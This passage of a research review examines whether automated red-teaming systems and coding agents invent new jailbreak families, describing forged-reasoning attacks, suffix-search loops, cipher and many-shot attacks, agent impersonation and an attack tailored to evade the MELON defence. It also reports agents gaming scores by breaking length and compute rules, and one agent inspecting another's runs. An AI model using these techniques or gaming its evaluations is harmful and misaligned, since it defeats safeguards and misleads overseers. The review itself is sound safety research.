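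But knowledge of the attack could have reached GPT-Red in several ways. Kuo and Zhang's paper was also their final report to OpenAI on early safety testing of o3-mini, so somebody at the company had probably read about forged reasoning in 2025. An OpenAI researcher hosted the symposium where Ye and Cui presented. GPT-Red started from GPT-5.5, which may have been trained on discussions of the attack. The same objection applies to any attacker built on a recent language model. The GPT-Red paper doesn't identify the model behind the precursor that first found the attack.

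The attack's late appearance doesn't rule out recall either, because training does little to favor a complicated trick while simple ones still earn rewards.

GPT-5.1's weakness is ambiguous evidence. The model came out months after Kuo and colleagues published their results, and it still failed about 95% of the time. Perhaps the people who trained its defences didn't know about forged reasoning, which would make them less likely to have passed the idea on to GPT-Red. Or they may have known about the attack and failed to stop it. Roe and colleagues thought it plausible that OpenAI had trained gpt-oss-20b against manipulated reasoning, because the model sometimes began by agreeing to a request and then reasoned its way to a refusal.

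The record therefore supports the view that people found the attack first. It is plausible but unproven that the trained attacker rediscovered it independently, and there is no direct evidence for any of the possible routes of human influence. OpenAI could greatly strengthen the case for rediscovery by publishing the date of the first fake chain of thought in its training logs, the end date of the original attacker's training text, and any human attacks used in preparing the model. If the training text ended before February 2025, the attacker could not have learned the idea from the paper by Kuo and colleagues or the contest entry.

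### Did GPT-Red do better than human red-teamers?

OpenAI also compared GPT-Red with people who competed in a late 2025 contest described by Dziemian and colleagues. The contestants tried to hijack AI agents by hiding instructions in the material the agents read. OpenAI recreated the scenarios, removed the human attacks and had GPT-Red write new ones. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for people.

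GPT-Red had a considerable advantage because it could test each attack on the defender and revise it before submitting it. Wallace and colleagues also tried GPT-5.5 without training it as an attacker. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the people when it had to write a single attack without testing it, and much better when it could query the defender. Access to the defender therefore explains part of the gap between GPT-Red and the people, though GPT-Red's training raised its success further.

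Neither the post nor the paper gives the number of attempts people made, which could matter a lot. An attacker with a 13% chance on each independent try would have an 84% chance of at least one success in 13 tries. The researchers note that GPT-Red's success rates in this setup are higher than a real attacker could expect, because OpenAI left out the safeguards that surround the model in its products.

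In a more realistic test, GPT-Red attacked a working AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents too, and cancel another customer's order. The attack relied on impersonation, using fake metadata to make its message appear to come from a trusted administrator.

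These tests measure success at goals that people had set, in places that people had chosen, so they don't show who is better at thinking of new kinds of attack. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that people may find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red would not.

OpenAI had made a more direct claim about originality in December 2025, when it said that an automated attacker it had trained against the agent in its Atlas browser had found strategies absent from its human red-teaming. To verify this, outsiders would need the attacks from both the automated attacker and the human testers, along with a rule for deciding when two attacks use the same strategy. They could test whether a published example works, but that wouldn't show what the human testers had tried. The fake chain-of-thought case is another reason for caution, because an attack can be new to a company's red team after others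 have published it.

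## Can AI agents invent new attack algorithms?

AI agents have designed search algorithms that find adversarial suffixes better than the published ones do, but mostly by combining and tuning algorithms that people had written. Agents that work on readable attacks have done much the same with known jailbreak techniques. In the three main experiments, all from 2026, no agent clearly invented a new jailbreak family.

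Finding an attack string is a different job from designing the procedure that finds it. People wrote the program that found GCG's suffixes. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) also presents a fully automated attack whose algorithm people spent months designing. A coding agent, a language model that can write and run programs, could take over the design work too.

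### The Claudini loop

In *Claudini* (2026), Panfilov, Romov and colleagues gave this work to several agents, mainly Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The team adapted autoresearch, a method that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in March 2026. An agent repeatedly edits a program, tests it and builds on the results. Each round has four steps.

1. The agent reads the code and scores of existing algorithms, including its own earlier ones.
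2. It designs a new search algorithm and writes it as a program.
3. It runs the program on a fixed set of training targets.
4. It records the result and what to try next.

The agent writes algorithms that search for suffixes, rather than writing the suffixes itself. These algorithms are all designed to minimize the same loss as GCG. The agent started with 33 methods that people had published between 2019 and 2026, including GCG and AutoPrompt. The researchers had removed the jailbreak-specific parts of these methods, such as penalties for refusal phrases.

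Every algorithm gets the same amount of computation, because otherwise an agent could lower the loss just by testing more suffixes. The researchers estimate that running a model with N parameters takes 2N arithmetic operations per token, and that computing a gradient takes another 4N. Testing a suffix by running a 7-billion-parameter model on 25 tokens therefore takes 2 × 7 × 10⁹ × 25, or 3.5 × 10¹¹ operations. In the main task, each algorithm could use 10¹⁷ operations, enough for roughly 290,000 such tests. That is slightly more than a full run of GCG uses.

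In this task, an algorithm has to find 15 tokens that make a model output 10 target tokens, which the researchers picked at random from the model's vocabulary. There is no harmful request. In an ordinary jailbreak, an algorithm might do well by using a trick that suits the target text, such as concentrating on the word "Sure". Random text has no meaning or pattern to exploit, so a low loss is better evidence that the algorithm is good at searching.

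The task still left one shortcut, because the suffix is longer than the target and can contain it. Within eight attempts, GPT-5.5 was starting its search from a suffix that included the target. Its loss fell to 0.09, the lowest of any agent, although its algorithm was no better at searching. The researchers told it to stop using the shortcut and left the result out of their main comparison.

### Were the new algorithms better?

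The researchers compared Claude with Optuna, a standard program for tuning numerical settings. Optuna made 100 attempts to improve each of 25 published methods, and its best loss was 1.41. Claude's sixth algorithm had a lower loss than that, and its 82nd reached 0.12, so the agent was doing more than choosing good settings.

The 82nd algorithm also had the lower average loss on new targets across five models, at 1.85 compared with 2.51 for the best method tuned by Optuna. But it did worse than GCG on Llama-2-7B, with a loss of 4.49 compared with 4.15 for GCG with its original settings and 3.05 for GCG after tuning. Claude had run 44 of its 100 experiments on that model, so a lack of experiments there doesn't explain the poor result.

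Algorithms that the agents developed on random targets also worked for prompt injection. Against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist such attacks, the best ones succeeded on all 50 test tasks, while the best tuned method succeeded on 82%. In two other runs, Claude used a single harmful request to develop algorithms against an OpenAI model that screens messages. On 40 new requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the algorithms from these runs succeeded on 75% and 80%, while the best published method succeeded on 48%. The published methods apparently kept their original settings in this test, so some of the gap may come from tuning.

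### Where the improvements came from

The researchers traced how each of Claude's algorithms descended from earlier ones. Most progress came from combining published methods and adjusting their settings. In the run on random targets, Claude started from ADC, a method that begins with a blend of many tokens at each position and gradually narrows it to one. Claude added a gradient-rescaling technique from another method, then merged two of its own versions. The 82nd algorithm is a tuned version of the result. At least 87 of the run's 124 algorithms changed only the settings of an earlier one.

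When tuning stopped helping, Claude added ways to escape a local optimum, which is a suffix that no small change improves even though a quite different suffix would be better. For example, if changing either of two tokens alone raises the loss but changing both lowers it, a search that changes one token at a time will get stuck. When progress stalled, Claude's algorithms randomly replaced some tokens and continued the search from there.

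These mechanisms are at most new to this kind of attack, though *Claudini* calls them the main source of genuinely new ideas. One of them, iterated local search, repeatedly alters the best solution so far and searches again from the result. *Claudini* itself cites a 2003 handbook chapter on this method.

The tuned merger got the best result on random targets, with a loss of 0.12, compared with 0.37 for the algorithms that used the new mechanisms. Iterated local search may have been more useful against the screening model, where the stronger of the two algorithms combined it with an existing variant of GCG. The researchers didn't test that algorithm without iterated local search.

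### Taking away the library

To test how much the agents depended on published methods, the researchers reran them with only GCG as a starting point. The losses below are the best each agent reached on the training targets. They appear to be averages per token, so each can be converted to the typical probability the model assigns to a target token.

| Agent | With all 33 methods | With GCG only |
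|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.12 (89%) | 2.12 (12%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.06 (35%) | 6.03 (0.2%) |

The model has to produce ten tokens in a row, so the difference compounds. The whole sequence has a probability of about 30% when each token is at 89%, but less than one in a billion when each is at 12%.

The agents could use the internet in the second condition, so it didn't test invention from nothing either. Claude found a published method called Probe Sampling online and downloaded the smaller model it needed. GPT-5.5 mostly adjusted GCG's settings. It also found that a Claude run was using the same computers, looked at Claude's algorithms and tried to build on them. The researchers stopped the GPT-5.5 run and restarted it from an earlier point.

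This is strong evidence that the agents' success depended on human-made seeds. The paper seems to report one run for each condition, so the exact gaps are uncertain. Claude's loss of 2.12 was still lower than the 3.78 of the strongest library method with its original settings. Claude could improve considerably with few seeds, but it did so by looking for another published method.

### Two agents, one algorithm

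Moonshot AI's model Kimi K2.6 independently arrived at the same combination of ADC and rescaled gradients as Claude. The two algorithms differed only in a few settings and in one detail equivalent to a change of setting. The researchers suggest that this combination may be a local optimum, a design that agents reach easily and then struggle to improve.

The agreement between the two agents is weaker evidence that the idea is a natural solution than agreement between independent inventors would be, because both agents had the same library, the same score and very similar instructions. Claude's two runs against the screening model produced quite different algorithms, so agents don't always converge even when they are copies of the same model.

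### Gaming the score

In the first of those two runs, Claude began to exploit the scoring after about 95 algorithms. It made suffixes longer than the rules allowed, looked for lucky random starting points and began new searches from the best suffix of the previous search. This last method got around the limit on computation by spreading one search over many runs. The training loss fell to 0.03, but the suffixes did not work well on new requests.

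About half of the run's 189 algorithms came after this change, so the number of versions an agent produces is a poor measure of how much it has discovered. The researchers caught the problem because they tested the algorithms on requests the agent couldn't see. They could also step in when an agent gamed the score or got stuck, so the loop sometimes involved human judgement.

### Does the set-up limit novelty?

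The researchers acknowledge seeing no "fundamental algorithmic novelty". They argue that their set-up may be the reason, and that the results are only a lower bound on what agents can do. In each round, the agent had to write a complete algorithm and run a complete attack, whereas a human researcher can test part of an idea, study why it fails and develop a sense of how the model behaves.

The record partly supports this argument. Claude tried several unusual changes to ADC that performed very badly the first time, and the published lineage shows no tuned versions of them. Some may have needed several more changes to become useful. Claude was also instructed to reach a lower loss than existing methods, which made tuning a method that already worked well the safest choice.

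But the set-up let Claude return to a bad first attempt. The researchers didn't limit how many tokens it could use to think about an experiment, and every failed algorithm stayed available. The set-up alone also seems unlikely to explain why the agents did far worse when people supplied fewer ideas as seeds, since both conditions had the same kind of loop.

A better test would keep the library, the agent and the total computation the same, and vary only whether the agent could run small, partial experiments. If most of its progress still came from recombination even with such experiments, the set-up would be an unlikely explanation. Without that test, the argument is plausible but unproven.

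Even a completely original optimizer from this loop would not be a new jailbreak family, because the researchers had fixed the loss and the form of the attack. The agents could only find better ways to produce adversarial suffixes.

### Letting an agent rewrite the whole attack

*AUTORISE* (Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri, 2026) gave an agent more freedom. The agent, Claude Opus 4.6, edits a program that produces readable jailbreaks. The program chooses a technique, usually has a language model write the prompt, and sends the prompt to a target. Three other models vote on whether the reply is harmful. The agent then reads the results and revises the program, keeping a change only if the score rises. The success rate makes up 60% of the score, and the rest rewards varied prompts and successes across different targets and kinds of harm.

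The program started with nine techniques devised by people, including DAN-style characters, encodings, hypothetical questions, harmful examples and gradual escalation. The agent's instructions suggested more, such as mixing languages and impersonating someone in authority, and told it to invent techniques that weren't in the literature.

Gautam and colleagues ran three versions of the agent against GPT-4.1, for 30 rounds each, to measure how much this freedom helped. The second version is similar to a strategy library like AutoDAN-Turbo's.

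| What the agent could change | Average success rate, rounds 18 to 30 |
|---|---|
| Numerical settings | 46% |
| Settings and written descriptions of techniques | 64% |
| The whole program | 79% |

The unrestricted agent wrote eight functions that assemble prompts in the style of institutional documents. It also changed the program to choose techniques according to the kind of harm. Gautam and colleagues call the eight functions "structurally novel", but they describe seven as fusions of the original techniques, and the eighth mixes parts of the others. The prompts look like new members of a known family, because they mostly give the model a professional role and a reason to be thorough, much like the expert roles that trained attackers had settled on.

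The comparison isn't entirely fair either. In its second round, the unrestricted agent added five techniques it knew from earlier AutoRISE runs to the nine starting techniques, along with other changes, and its success rate rose from 21% to 50%. The agent that could change only numbers was also allowed to use knowledge from earlier runs, but it couldn't add techniques. Each version ran once against one target, so chance may account for some of the difference.

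### Were the cipher and many-shot attacks inventions?

Gautam and colleagues make a stronger claim, that the agent produced "structural inventions" in a longer run against GPT-5.4 and o4-mini, two OpenAI models that resisted the original techniques. The first was a program that sends requests in a randomly generated cipher, which the agent wrote after 100 rounds with a success rate of only a few per cent. The second, added about 20 rounds later, was an attack on o4-mini that puts a series of example questions and answers before the request. Together, the two attacks produced 97% of the run's jailbreaks.

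People had published both ideas in 2024. The cipher attack closely matches bijection learning and shares part of its name. The other attack resembles many-shot jailbreaking, but its 12 examples don't show the model answering anything forbidden, so they may work for a somewhat different reason. The paper cites neither the bijection study nor the many-shot one.

The starting program contained neither attack in this form, although it did include simpler encodings and harmful examples. Claude Opus 4.6's training data very probably included descriptions of both attacks, and according to its notes, the model was trying techniques from recent literature in the rounds before the cipher appeared. It therefore more likely recalled the attacks than rediscovered them independently.

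The agent did contribute a good deal of experimental work, turning published ideas into working attacks on newer models for about $75 in model fees. Its first cipher prompts succeeded once in 19 attempts, and it needed a dozen rounds of corrections to reach success rates between 33% and 60% on GPT-5.4. It found that o4-mini blocked the cipher, and learned to send each target the attack that worked on it. A set of 200 prompts from the run later succeeded 12.2% of the time on GPT-5.4, compared with 1.4% for the best of eight existing sets. Some of those older sets contain plain harmful requests, so they aren't all strong comparisons.

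### Keeping explanations instead of attacks

AutoRISE and Claudini keep whatever improves a score, and people may still have to work out why it worked. *Agent Hacks Agents* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tries to find the reason. It attacks the coding agents Claude Code and Codex through harmful requests in the user's messages or through prompt injection, which hides text in material the agents read.

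Before writing an attack, the system writes a hypothesis about why the attack should succeed, what condition it needs and what observation would refute the hypothesis. After the attack, another language model compares the target's response with the hypothesis and marks the hypothesis as confirmed, falsified or inconclusive. Writing the hypothesis first makes it harder to invent an explanation for a lucky success.

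An explanation enters the final collection if it has at least three confirmations, at least one of them from a successful attack, and

(c + 1) / (n + 2) ≥ 0.6

where c is the number of confirmations and n the number of conclusive tests. Three confirmations in four tests give 4/6, or 0.67, which is enough. Three in five give 4/7, or 0.57, which is not. One explanation that passed says that a target may accept a claim of ownership instead of checking the user's right to do something. Seeing the target check would count against it. The system recorded eight confirmations and no falsifications.

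This method recognises patterns more carefully than AutoDAN-Turbo, which compares two prompts. But a language model still judges whether the evidence fits, and it may accept a plausible explanation too readily.

The collection started empty, but people supplied the tasks, harmful goals and judges through three existing benchmarks. For injected text, they also supplied example attacks from a public contest. The models that wrote the hypotheses, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, had probably been trained on text about many published jailbreaks.

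The system produced 117 explanations, which Mao and colleagues sort into eight groups. These include false claims of authorization, harm divided into innocent-looking steps, fictional settings and fake signs of trustworthiness. Most of these groups are familiar from earlier attacks, and the researchers don't claim that they are new jailbreak families. They present the storing of a testable explanation instead of a working attack as new.

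Such explanations seem to be useful. With one attempt at each new task, attacks based on them succeeded 47.0% of the time on average, compared with 32.8% for the strongest competing search method. Some of this advantage comes from the choice of model, because the competitors had used a different one, Qwen-3.7-Max, to develop their attacks. When the researchers ran their own system with that model against one target, it tied with the best competitor on one benchmark and led by about 11 percentage points on another and 1 point on the third. Success also fell by 13.4 points on average when the researchers removed the requirement to say what would refute a hypothesis, which is better evidence that the explanations themselves matter.

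Mao and colleagues also used the explanations to design defences. For each of the seven groups that occurred on one benchmark, they added a safeguard against the condition the attacks were thought to need, such as an authorization check before a privileged action. Attack success fell by an average of 36 points. This supports the explanations, because defences based on wrong ones would probably have reduced it less.

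The researchers tested each individual safeguard only on attacks from its own group, so their results don't establish that the groups are separate families. They could find out by testing every safeguard on every group. If an authorization check also stopped the attacks framed as fiction, for example, both groups probably exploit the same weakness.

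## How can the novelty of an attack be measured, and what have the measurements shown?

No measure can yet reliably show whether an attack belongs to a new jailbreak family. The largest attempt to build one found that jailbreaks from late 2024 mostly resembled mixtures of earlier ones, but its method could miss a new family. Other studies compare how often human and automated attacks succeed. Their results conflict, and none clearly records a new family found by automated search.

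People usually judge whether an attack is novel by reading a few successful prompts and deciding whether the trick looks familiar. In *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, Dabas, Huynh and colleagues (2026) tested novelty on a much larger scale. They hypothesized that new jailbreaks are "largely recombinations of adversarial skills from previous attacks". A skill here means a single device within a prompt, such as making a request look like academic work.

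### A dictionary of jailbreak skills

The study had four main steps.

1. The researchers collected attacks from 32 papers published between November 2022 and November 2024.
2. An automated pipeline extracted 16,901 skills from them.
3. The researchers compressed the skills from attacks before 15 August 2024 into a dictionary of about 397 "primitives", and language models wrote readable descriptions.
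4. They tried to rebuild the skills in later attacks from these primitives.

The project page for *Adversarial Déjà Vu* gives a compression ratio of about 35 to 1. At that ratio, the dictionary would summarize roughly 14,000 skills, leaving about 3,000 for the test.

These methods represent each skill as a list of numbers. They then look for a weighted sum of a few dictionary entries that comes close to the skill. Researchers call the result sparse because it uses so few entries. Real lists contain many numbers with no obvious meaning, but an invented example with three can show the idea.

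Suppose the numbers measure how much a skill relies on authority, fiction and disguised wording, and the dictionary has one primitive for each. In a later attack, an official in a story makes the request in slightly odd language, so the numbers are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1. For each possible reconstruction, the program adds up the squared errors, plus a penalty of 0.05 for every primitive used.

| Primitives used | Squared error | Penalty | Total |
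|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 0.37 | 0.05 | 0.42 |
| Authority and fiction | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| All three | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The program selects authority and fiction, because adding the third primitive improves the match by less than the penalty for including it. The skill then counts as a combination of two old ones. If the skill depended on something outside the dictionary, every reconstruction would have a large error, which would be a sign of novelty.

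In the real test, the later skills needed an average of about five to seven primitives each. The researchers also scored how well the primitives explained them. The score rose as the dictionary covered more attacks, then levelled off at about 4.3 to 4.4. The researchers interpret the plateau as a sign that attacks are becoming less novel. The project page gives no scale for the score, so it is hard to tell how close the plateau is to a perfect explanation.

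### Could the dictionary miss a new family?

A language model can easily describe an unfamiliar trick in familiar words. AutoDAN-Turbo's summarizer seems to have done this when it described a past-tense prompt as a mixture of role and scenario. Bijection learning could cause the same problem, because a description such as "sends the request in a code" would match older cipher attacks and omit the new part, that the model learns the code from the prompt.

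Adversarial suffixes are probably the hardest case. A language model could describe one as a string of meaningless characters, which would make it look like an attack that adds random typos. The description would omit the suffix's most important feature, its effect inside the target model.

With a dictionary this large, the program may also find a match for almost any description. There are about 5 trillion ways to choose six primitives from 397, before the program sets their weights. A sum of six primitives still can't reproduce every skill, so a good match is some evidence of similarity. To judge how much, one would need to know how well the dictionary rebuilds text unrelated to jailbreaks, such as advice on sales techniques.

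A more direct check would be to remove every cipher skill from the dictionary and then try to rebuild the cipher attacks. If the score barely fell, it could not be used to detect a missing family.

The number of primitives is also slight evidence against the hypothesis. If a later attacker had reused an old skill, one or two primitives should usually have been enough to describe it. A skill that needs five to seven resembles several older skills without closely matching any of them, which is a weaker kind of repetition.

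The plateau also has more than one possible explanation. Attackers may have been running out of new ideas, as the researchers suggest. But any growing dictionary usually gains less from each addition, because the early entries cover the most common cases. A rare discovery might also barely change the average. If one skill in 50 scored 1 and the rest scored 4.4, the average would be about 4.33, within the range the researchers report.

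The conclusion is further limited because the later attacks come from only about three months, between mid-August and November 2024. They can't include forged reasoning, which Kuo and colleagues published in February 2025, or anything found by the trained attackers and coding agents of 2026. The sample also comes from research papers, so it leaves out any trick that users shared but researchers never wrote about.

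Dabas and colleagues found stronger evidence by training two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Zephyr 7B, to resist many combinations of the old skills. They report that the models became substantially more resistant to attacks left out of the training, including attacks over several turns, without refusing many more harmless requests. The improvement depended on covering more skills, not just on adding more training data.

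This result comes closer to testing novelty because it doesn't depend on whether the descriptions of two attacks sound alike. If training against old attacks stops a new one, the new attack probably exploits the same weakness as the old ones. Many of the later attacks therefore probably belonged to known families. The attacks that still worked after the training would be the best candidates for a new family, but an average success rate doesn't identify them.

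### Does the dictionary separate human and automated attacks?

The project page for *Adversarial Déjà Vu* pools attacks designed by people with those found by search and gives no separate scores for the two. It gives one example of a skill that appears in both kinds of attack. PAP, the persuasion attack by Zeng and colleagues, and AutoDAN-Turbo both make a request look academic.

This isn't good evidence that a program found the skill independently, because AutoDAN-Turbo may have derived it from the persuasion techniques that people gave it.

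Scoring automated and human attacks separately would be useful. If earlier skills explained automated attacks better than they explained human attacks from the same months, that would be fairly direct evidence that automated searches recombine more than people do. Researchers would still have to decide how to classify attacks like GPTFuzzer, which alters prompts that people wrote.

An attack's ancestry is easier to trace when the system that produced it saves every version. Claudini did this, and the saved versions showed that most progress came from combining and tuning published algorithms. Prompts posted online rarely come with such a record.

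### Why variety is not novelty

Researchers who build automated attacks often want varied prompts, and they need a way to measure variety. One common method uses embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. The distance between two embeddings a and b is often

distance(a, b) = 1 − (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

which is 0 when the two lists point in the same direction and grows as they diverge. A set of prompts counts as diverse if the average distance between pairs is large.

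The distance between two prompts can overstate or understate the novelty of an attack. Two role-play prompts, one set on a pirate ship and the other in a hospital, may be far apart even though they exploit the same weakness. A harmful request and its past-tense version should be very close because they share most of their words and meaning, yet changing the tense was often enough to get past a refusal. The distance also depends on the subject of the request, so a program could use the same prompt template to ask about a hundred different crimes, and its attacks would appear novel.

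Counting clusters, or groups of nearby embeddings, has the same weakness. The count also depends on how close two prompts must be to share a cluster. A strict cutoff could put every variant of DAN in its own cluster, while a loose one could combine DAN with appeals to authority. The groups Shen and colleagues found by edit distance had the same problem.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used a search designed to keep its attacks varied. It sorts them into a grid by length and diversity and keeps the best one in each cell. This prevents a single successful prompt from dominating the search, but all the attacks in the grid could still belong to one family.

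The search was mostly used for prompt injection and produced a wide range of attacks, using hexadecimal, Base64, misspellings, several languages, poems, computer code and fake system logs. Nasr and colleagues write that "at a glance" they noticed no completely new strategy. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the attacks, and its training data probably described many of these tricks, so the results are weak evidence that the search rediscovered them independently.

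A better measure would test whether defenses against known attacks also stop the new one. Researchers could train a model to resist every known family until even new wordings of those attacks mostly failed, then try the new attack on it. If the attack worked on 80% of requests before the training, a drop to 5% would mean it probably belongs to a known family, while a drop to only 70% would mean it may well belong to a new one.

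### Who succeeds more often?

Success rates don't measure novelty, and the main studies seem to conflict even on success. Mulla and colleagues found that automation did better in the hacking challenges on Crucible. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) found that people did better, as they did in the contest that Nasr and colleagues ran. *Jailbreaking to Jailbreak* (Kritz, Robinson and colleagues, 2025) found that language models could match professional red-teamers against GPT-4o.

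| Study | Human side | Automated side | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mulla and colleagues | Users who worked only by hand | Users who automated at least some attempts | Automation solved 69.5% of challenges, people 47.6% |
| Li and colleagues | Up to three professionals per request, over several turns | Any of six single-turn attacks | People led by 19.6 to 65.4 points on three defences |
| Kritz and colleagues | Professionals following a similar procedure | Language models with human guidance, over several turns | About equal on GPT-4o, with 97.5% for the best model |
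| Nasr and colleagues | Any contestant | One run of a search | People succeeded in 100% of scenarios, the search in 69% |

Much of the disagreement comes from what each study counted. Mulla and colleagues counted pairs of one user and one challenge, and classed a pair as "automated" if the user automated any session. Of the 347 automated pairs, 160 involved only automation, and 76.9% of those succeeded. The other 187 also included manual sessions, and 63.1% of those succeeded. The overall success rate for automated pairs may therefore include some solutions that people typed by hand.

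Automated sessions also averaged 472.5 attempts, compared with 8 for manual sessions. If each attempt independently had a 0.2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 1.6% in 8 attempts and 61% in 472.

Mulla and colleagues distinguish an attack's technique, which is the trick itself, from its execution, which is whether a person or a program carries it out. They report that even techniques usually associated with human creativity had a success rate 37.1 percentage points higher when users automated them. This is good evidence that automation can make a human idea more effective, though differences in skill may explain part of the gap.

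### Different rules for people and programs

In the study by Li and colleagues, the human attackers had the advantage of talking to the target for as many turns as they wanted, while all six automated attacks had to succeed in a single message. More than 91% of the successful human attacks on HarmBench took more than one turn.

The researchers tested four defences built on Llama 3 8B, using 240 harmful requests. Each red-teamer had 30 minutes per request, and most had tested at least three leading language models before their release. The six automated methods included GCG, PAIR and GPTFuzzer, and the researchers counted a request as broken if any of the six worked. People still did considerably better on the three defences that the team tested with both human and automated attacks.

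On the fourth defence, CYGNET, people succeeded 70.4% of the time. The automated rate was 0%, but it came from the paper that introduced the defence, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. People also did better against CYGNET than against RR, a related defence that was weaker against automated attacks, so ranking the two by automated results would give the wrong order for human attacks.

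A fairer comparison would have included an automated attack over several turns. Li and colleagues considered Crescendo but left it out because its code wasn't available at the time. They warn against treating the results as a one-to-one comparison or as proof that people are better attackers. The results do show that a defence can resist the standard automated attacks and still fail against people who hold an ordinary conversation.

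The contest run by Nasr and colleagues had more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. The researchers compared the participants with automated search on 29 scenarios, each combining a task, a defence and a target model. The scenarios tested prompt injections, so the results may not carry over to jailbreaks.

The human rate of 100% means that at least one person succeeded in every scenario. Usually fewer than 500 people tried each scenario, but that is still many independent attempts. The search ran only once per scenario, with up to 800 queries, and Nasr and colleagues think several runs would have helped it considerably.

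Individual results were much closer. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75% of them, slightly more than the search's 69%, and the other two did worse than the search. Whether people or automation did better therefore depends on whether the comparison uses the whole group, the best person or a more typical participant. The individual comparison is rough because these people didn't make the same number of attempts at each scenario.

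In OpenAI's later comparison, GPT-Red did far better than human contestants, but the comparison was also uneven because GPT-Red could test and revise its attacks before submitting them.

### How much help did the automated side get?

Kritz and colleagues call their method jailbreaking-to-jailbreak because a person first has to persuade a safety-trained model to attack other models. One of the researchers, an experienced red-teamer, wrote a long conversation arguing that jailbreaking would benefit safety. The team developed this conversation with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and it then worked on nearly all the other models they tried. The red-teamer also added general advice on jailbreaking models.

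After that, the attacker worked without further help. In each cycle it planned an attack, held a conversation with the target and reviewed what had happened. It first had up to ten cycles to try its own strategies. If these failed, it received eight strategies written by experienced red-teamers, one at a time, with up to ten cycles for each. A single request could therefore take up to 90 cycles.

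With Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the attacker, this procedure succeeded on 97.5% of 200 HarmBench requests to GPT-4o. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more resistant. The best attacker against it, OpenAI's o3, reached 60.5%, which was lower than the best of the other methods in the comparison. The human strategies helped more against Claude 3.5 Sonnet than against GPT-4o, which fits AutoRedTeamer's results.

People and the attacker model both contributed to the 97.5% success rate. The model contributed a lot by adapting a strategy to each request and learning from its failures. But people had persuaded it to take part, taught it general techniques and supplied further strategies to use when its own plans failed.

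### Did these studies record any new techniques?

In one example from Mulla and colleagues, an automated session succeeded on its 614th attempt with a slightly misspelled name for a hidden database table. In another, a person succeeded on the 12th attempt by turning a secret into the answer to a riddle. These examples show the value of persistence and of reframing a request, respectively, but neither trick seems to require a new jailbreak family. Mulla and colleagues don't identify a new technique or say who first thought of any technique.

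Li and colleagues sorted the human attacks into seven tactics, including obscuring a request, putting it in a fictional or urgent setting, and approaching it through harmless-looking steps. They had developed this list during earlier commercial work, and they compared the gradual approach to Crescendo and another published attack. The red-teamers had to choose one main tactic from the list for each success, so the classification could have hidden a new tactic. The team released 537 successful conversations with the red-teamers' notes, so other researchers can check for new tactics.

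Kritz and colleagues make the stronger claim that their attackers sometimes produce jailbreaks that neither people nor algorithms would come up with. Their main example, written by o3, is an unusually dense combination of familiar devices: reasons for needing the information, a historical setting, euphemisms and detailed expert language. People had also advised the attacker to keep using euphemisms and to include reasons why the activity was safe.

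The 2025 study also claims to be the first to introduce the idea of jailbreaking a model so that it will jailbreak others. People came up with this idea, and it had close precedents in 2023, when Shah and colleagues and a forum user both got GPT-4 to write jailbreaks. The 2025 study showed that a single conversation could get many recent models to jailbreak others, which is more a new way of producing attacks than a new family of them.

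The best candidate for a new automated technique comes from Nasr and colleagues' tests of a defence called MELON. MELON runs an AI agent twice, once on the user's task and once on a harmless request for a summary. If the agent takes the same action both times, MELON treats the action as caused by outside text. The automated search succeeded against MELON 76% of the time with no information about how the defence worked. When the researchers gave it a full description, it quickly began producing instructions that applied only during the user's real task, and its success rate rose to 95%.

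The program seems to have devised this condition itself, and the condition was a good response to the defence. But people had given the program an explanation of the defence, and telling a model to behave differently in different situations is not a new idea. The attack is also a prompt injection adapted to one defence. It is better evidence that a search can find a specific way around a known obstacle than that it can discover a general weakness nobody was looking for.

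The contest's rules didn't directly reward new techniques either. A successful attack earned 5,000 points minus the number of tokens it used, and the shortest successful attack on each challenge earned $200. The organisers hoped this would encourage innovation, but a contestant could also win by shortening a known attack.

A contest aimed at novelty could instead pay for attacks that still work on a model trained against all known families. Reviewers would look for earlier published examples without knowing whether a person or a program had written the attack. People and programs would need the same number of attempts and conversation turns, and the organisers would have to save every attempt so that they could trace a successful technique to where it first appeared.
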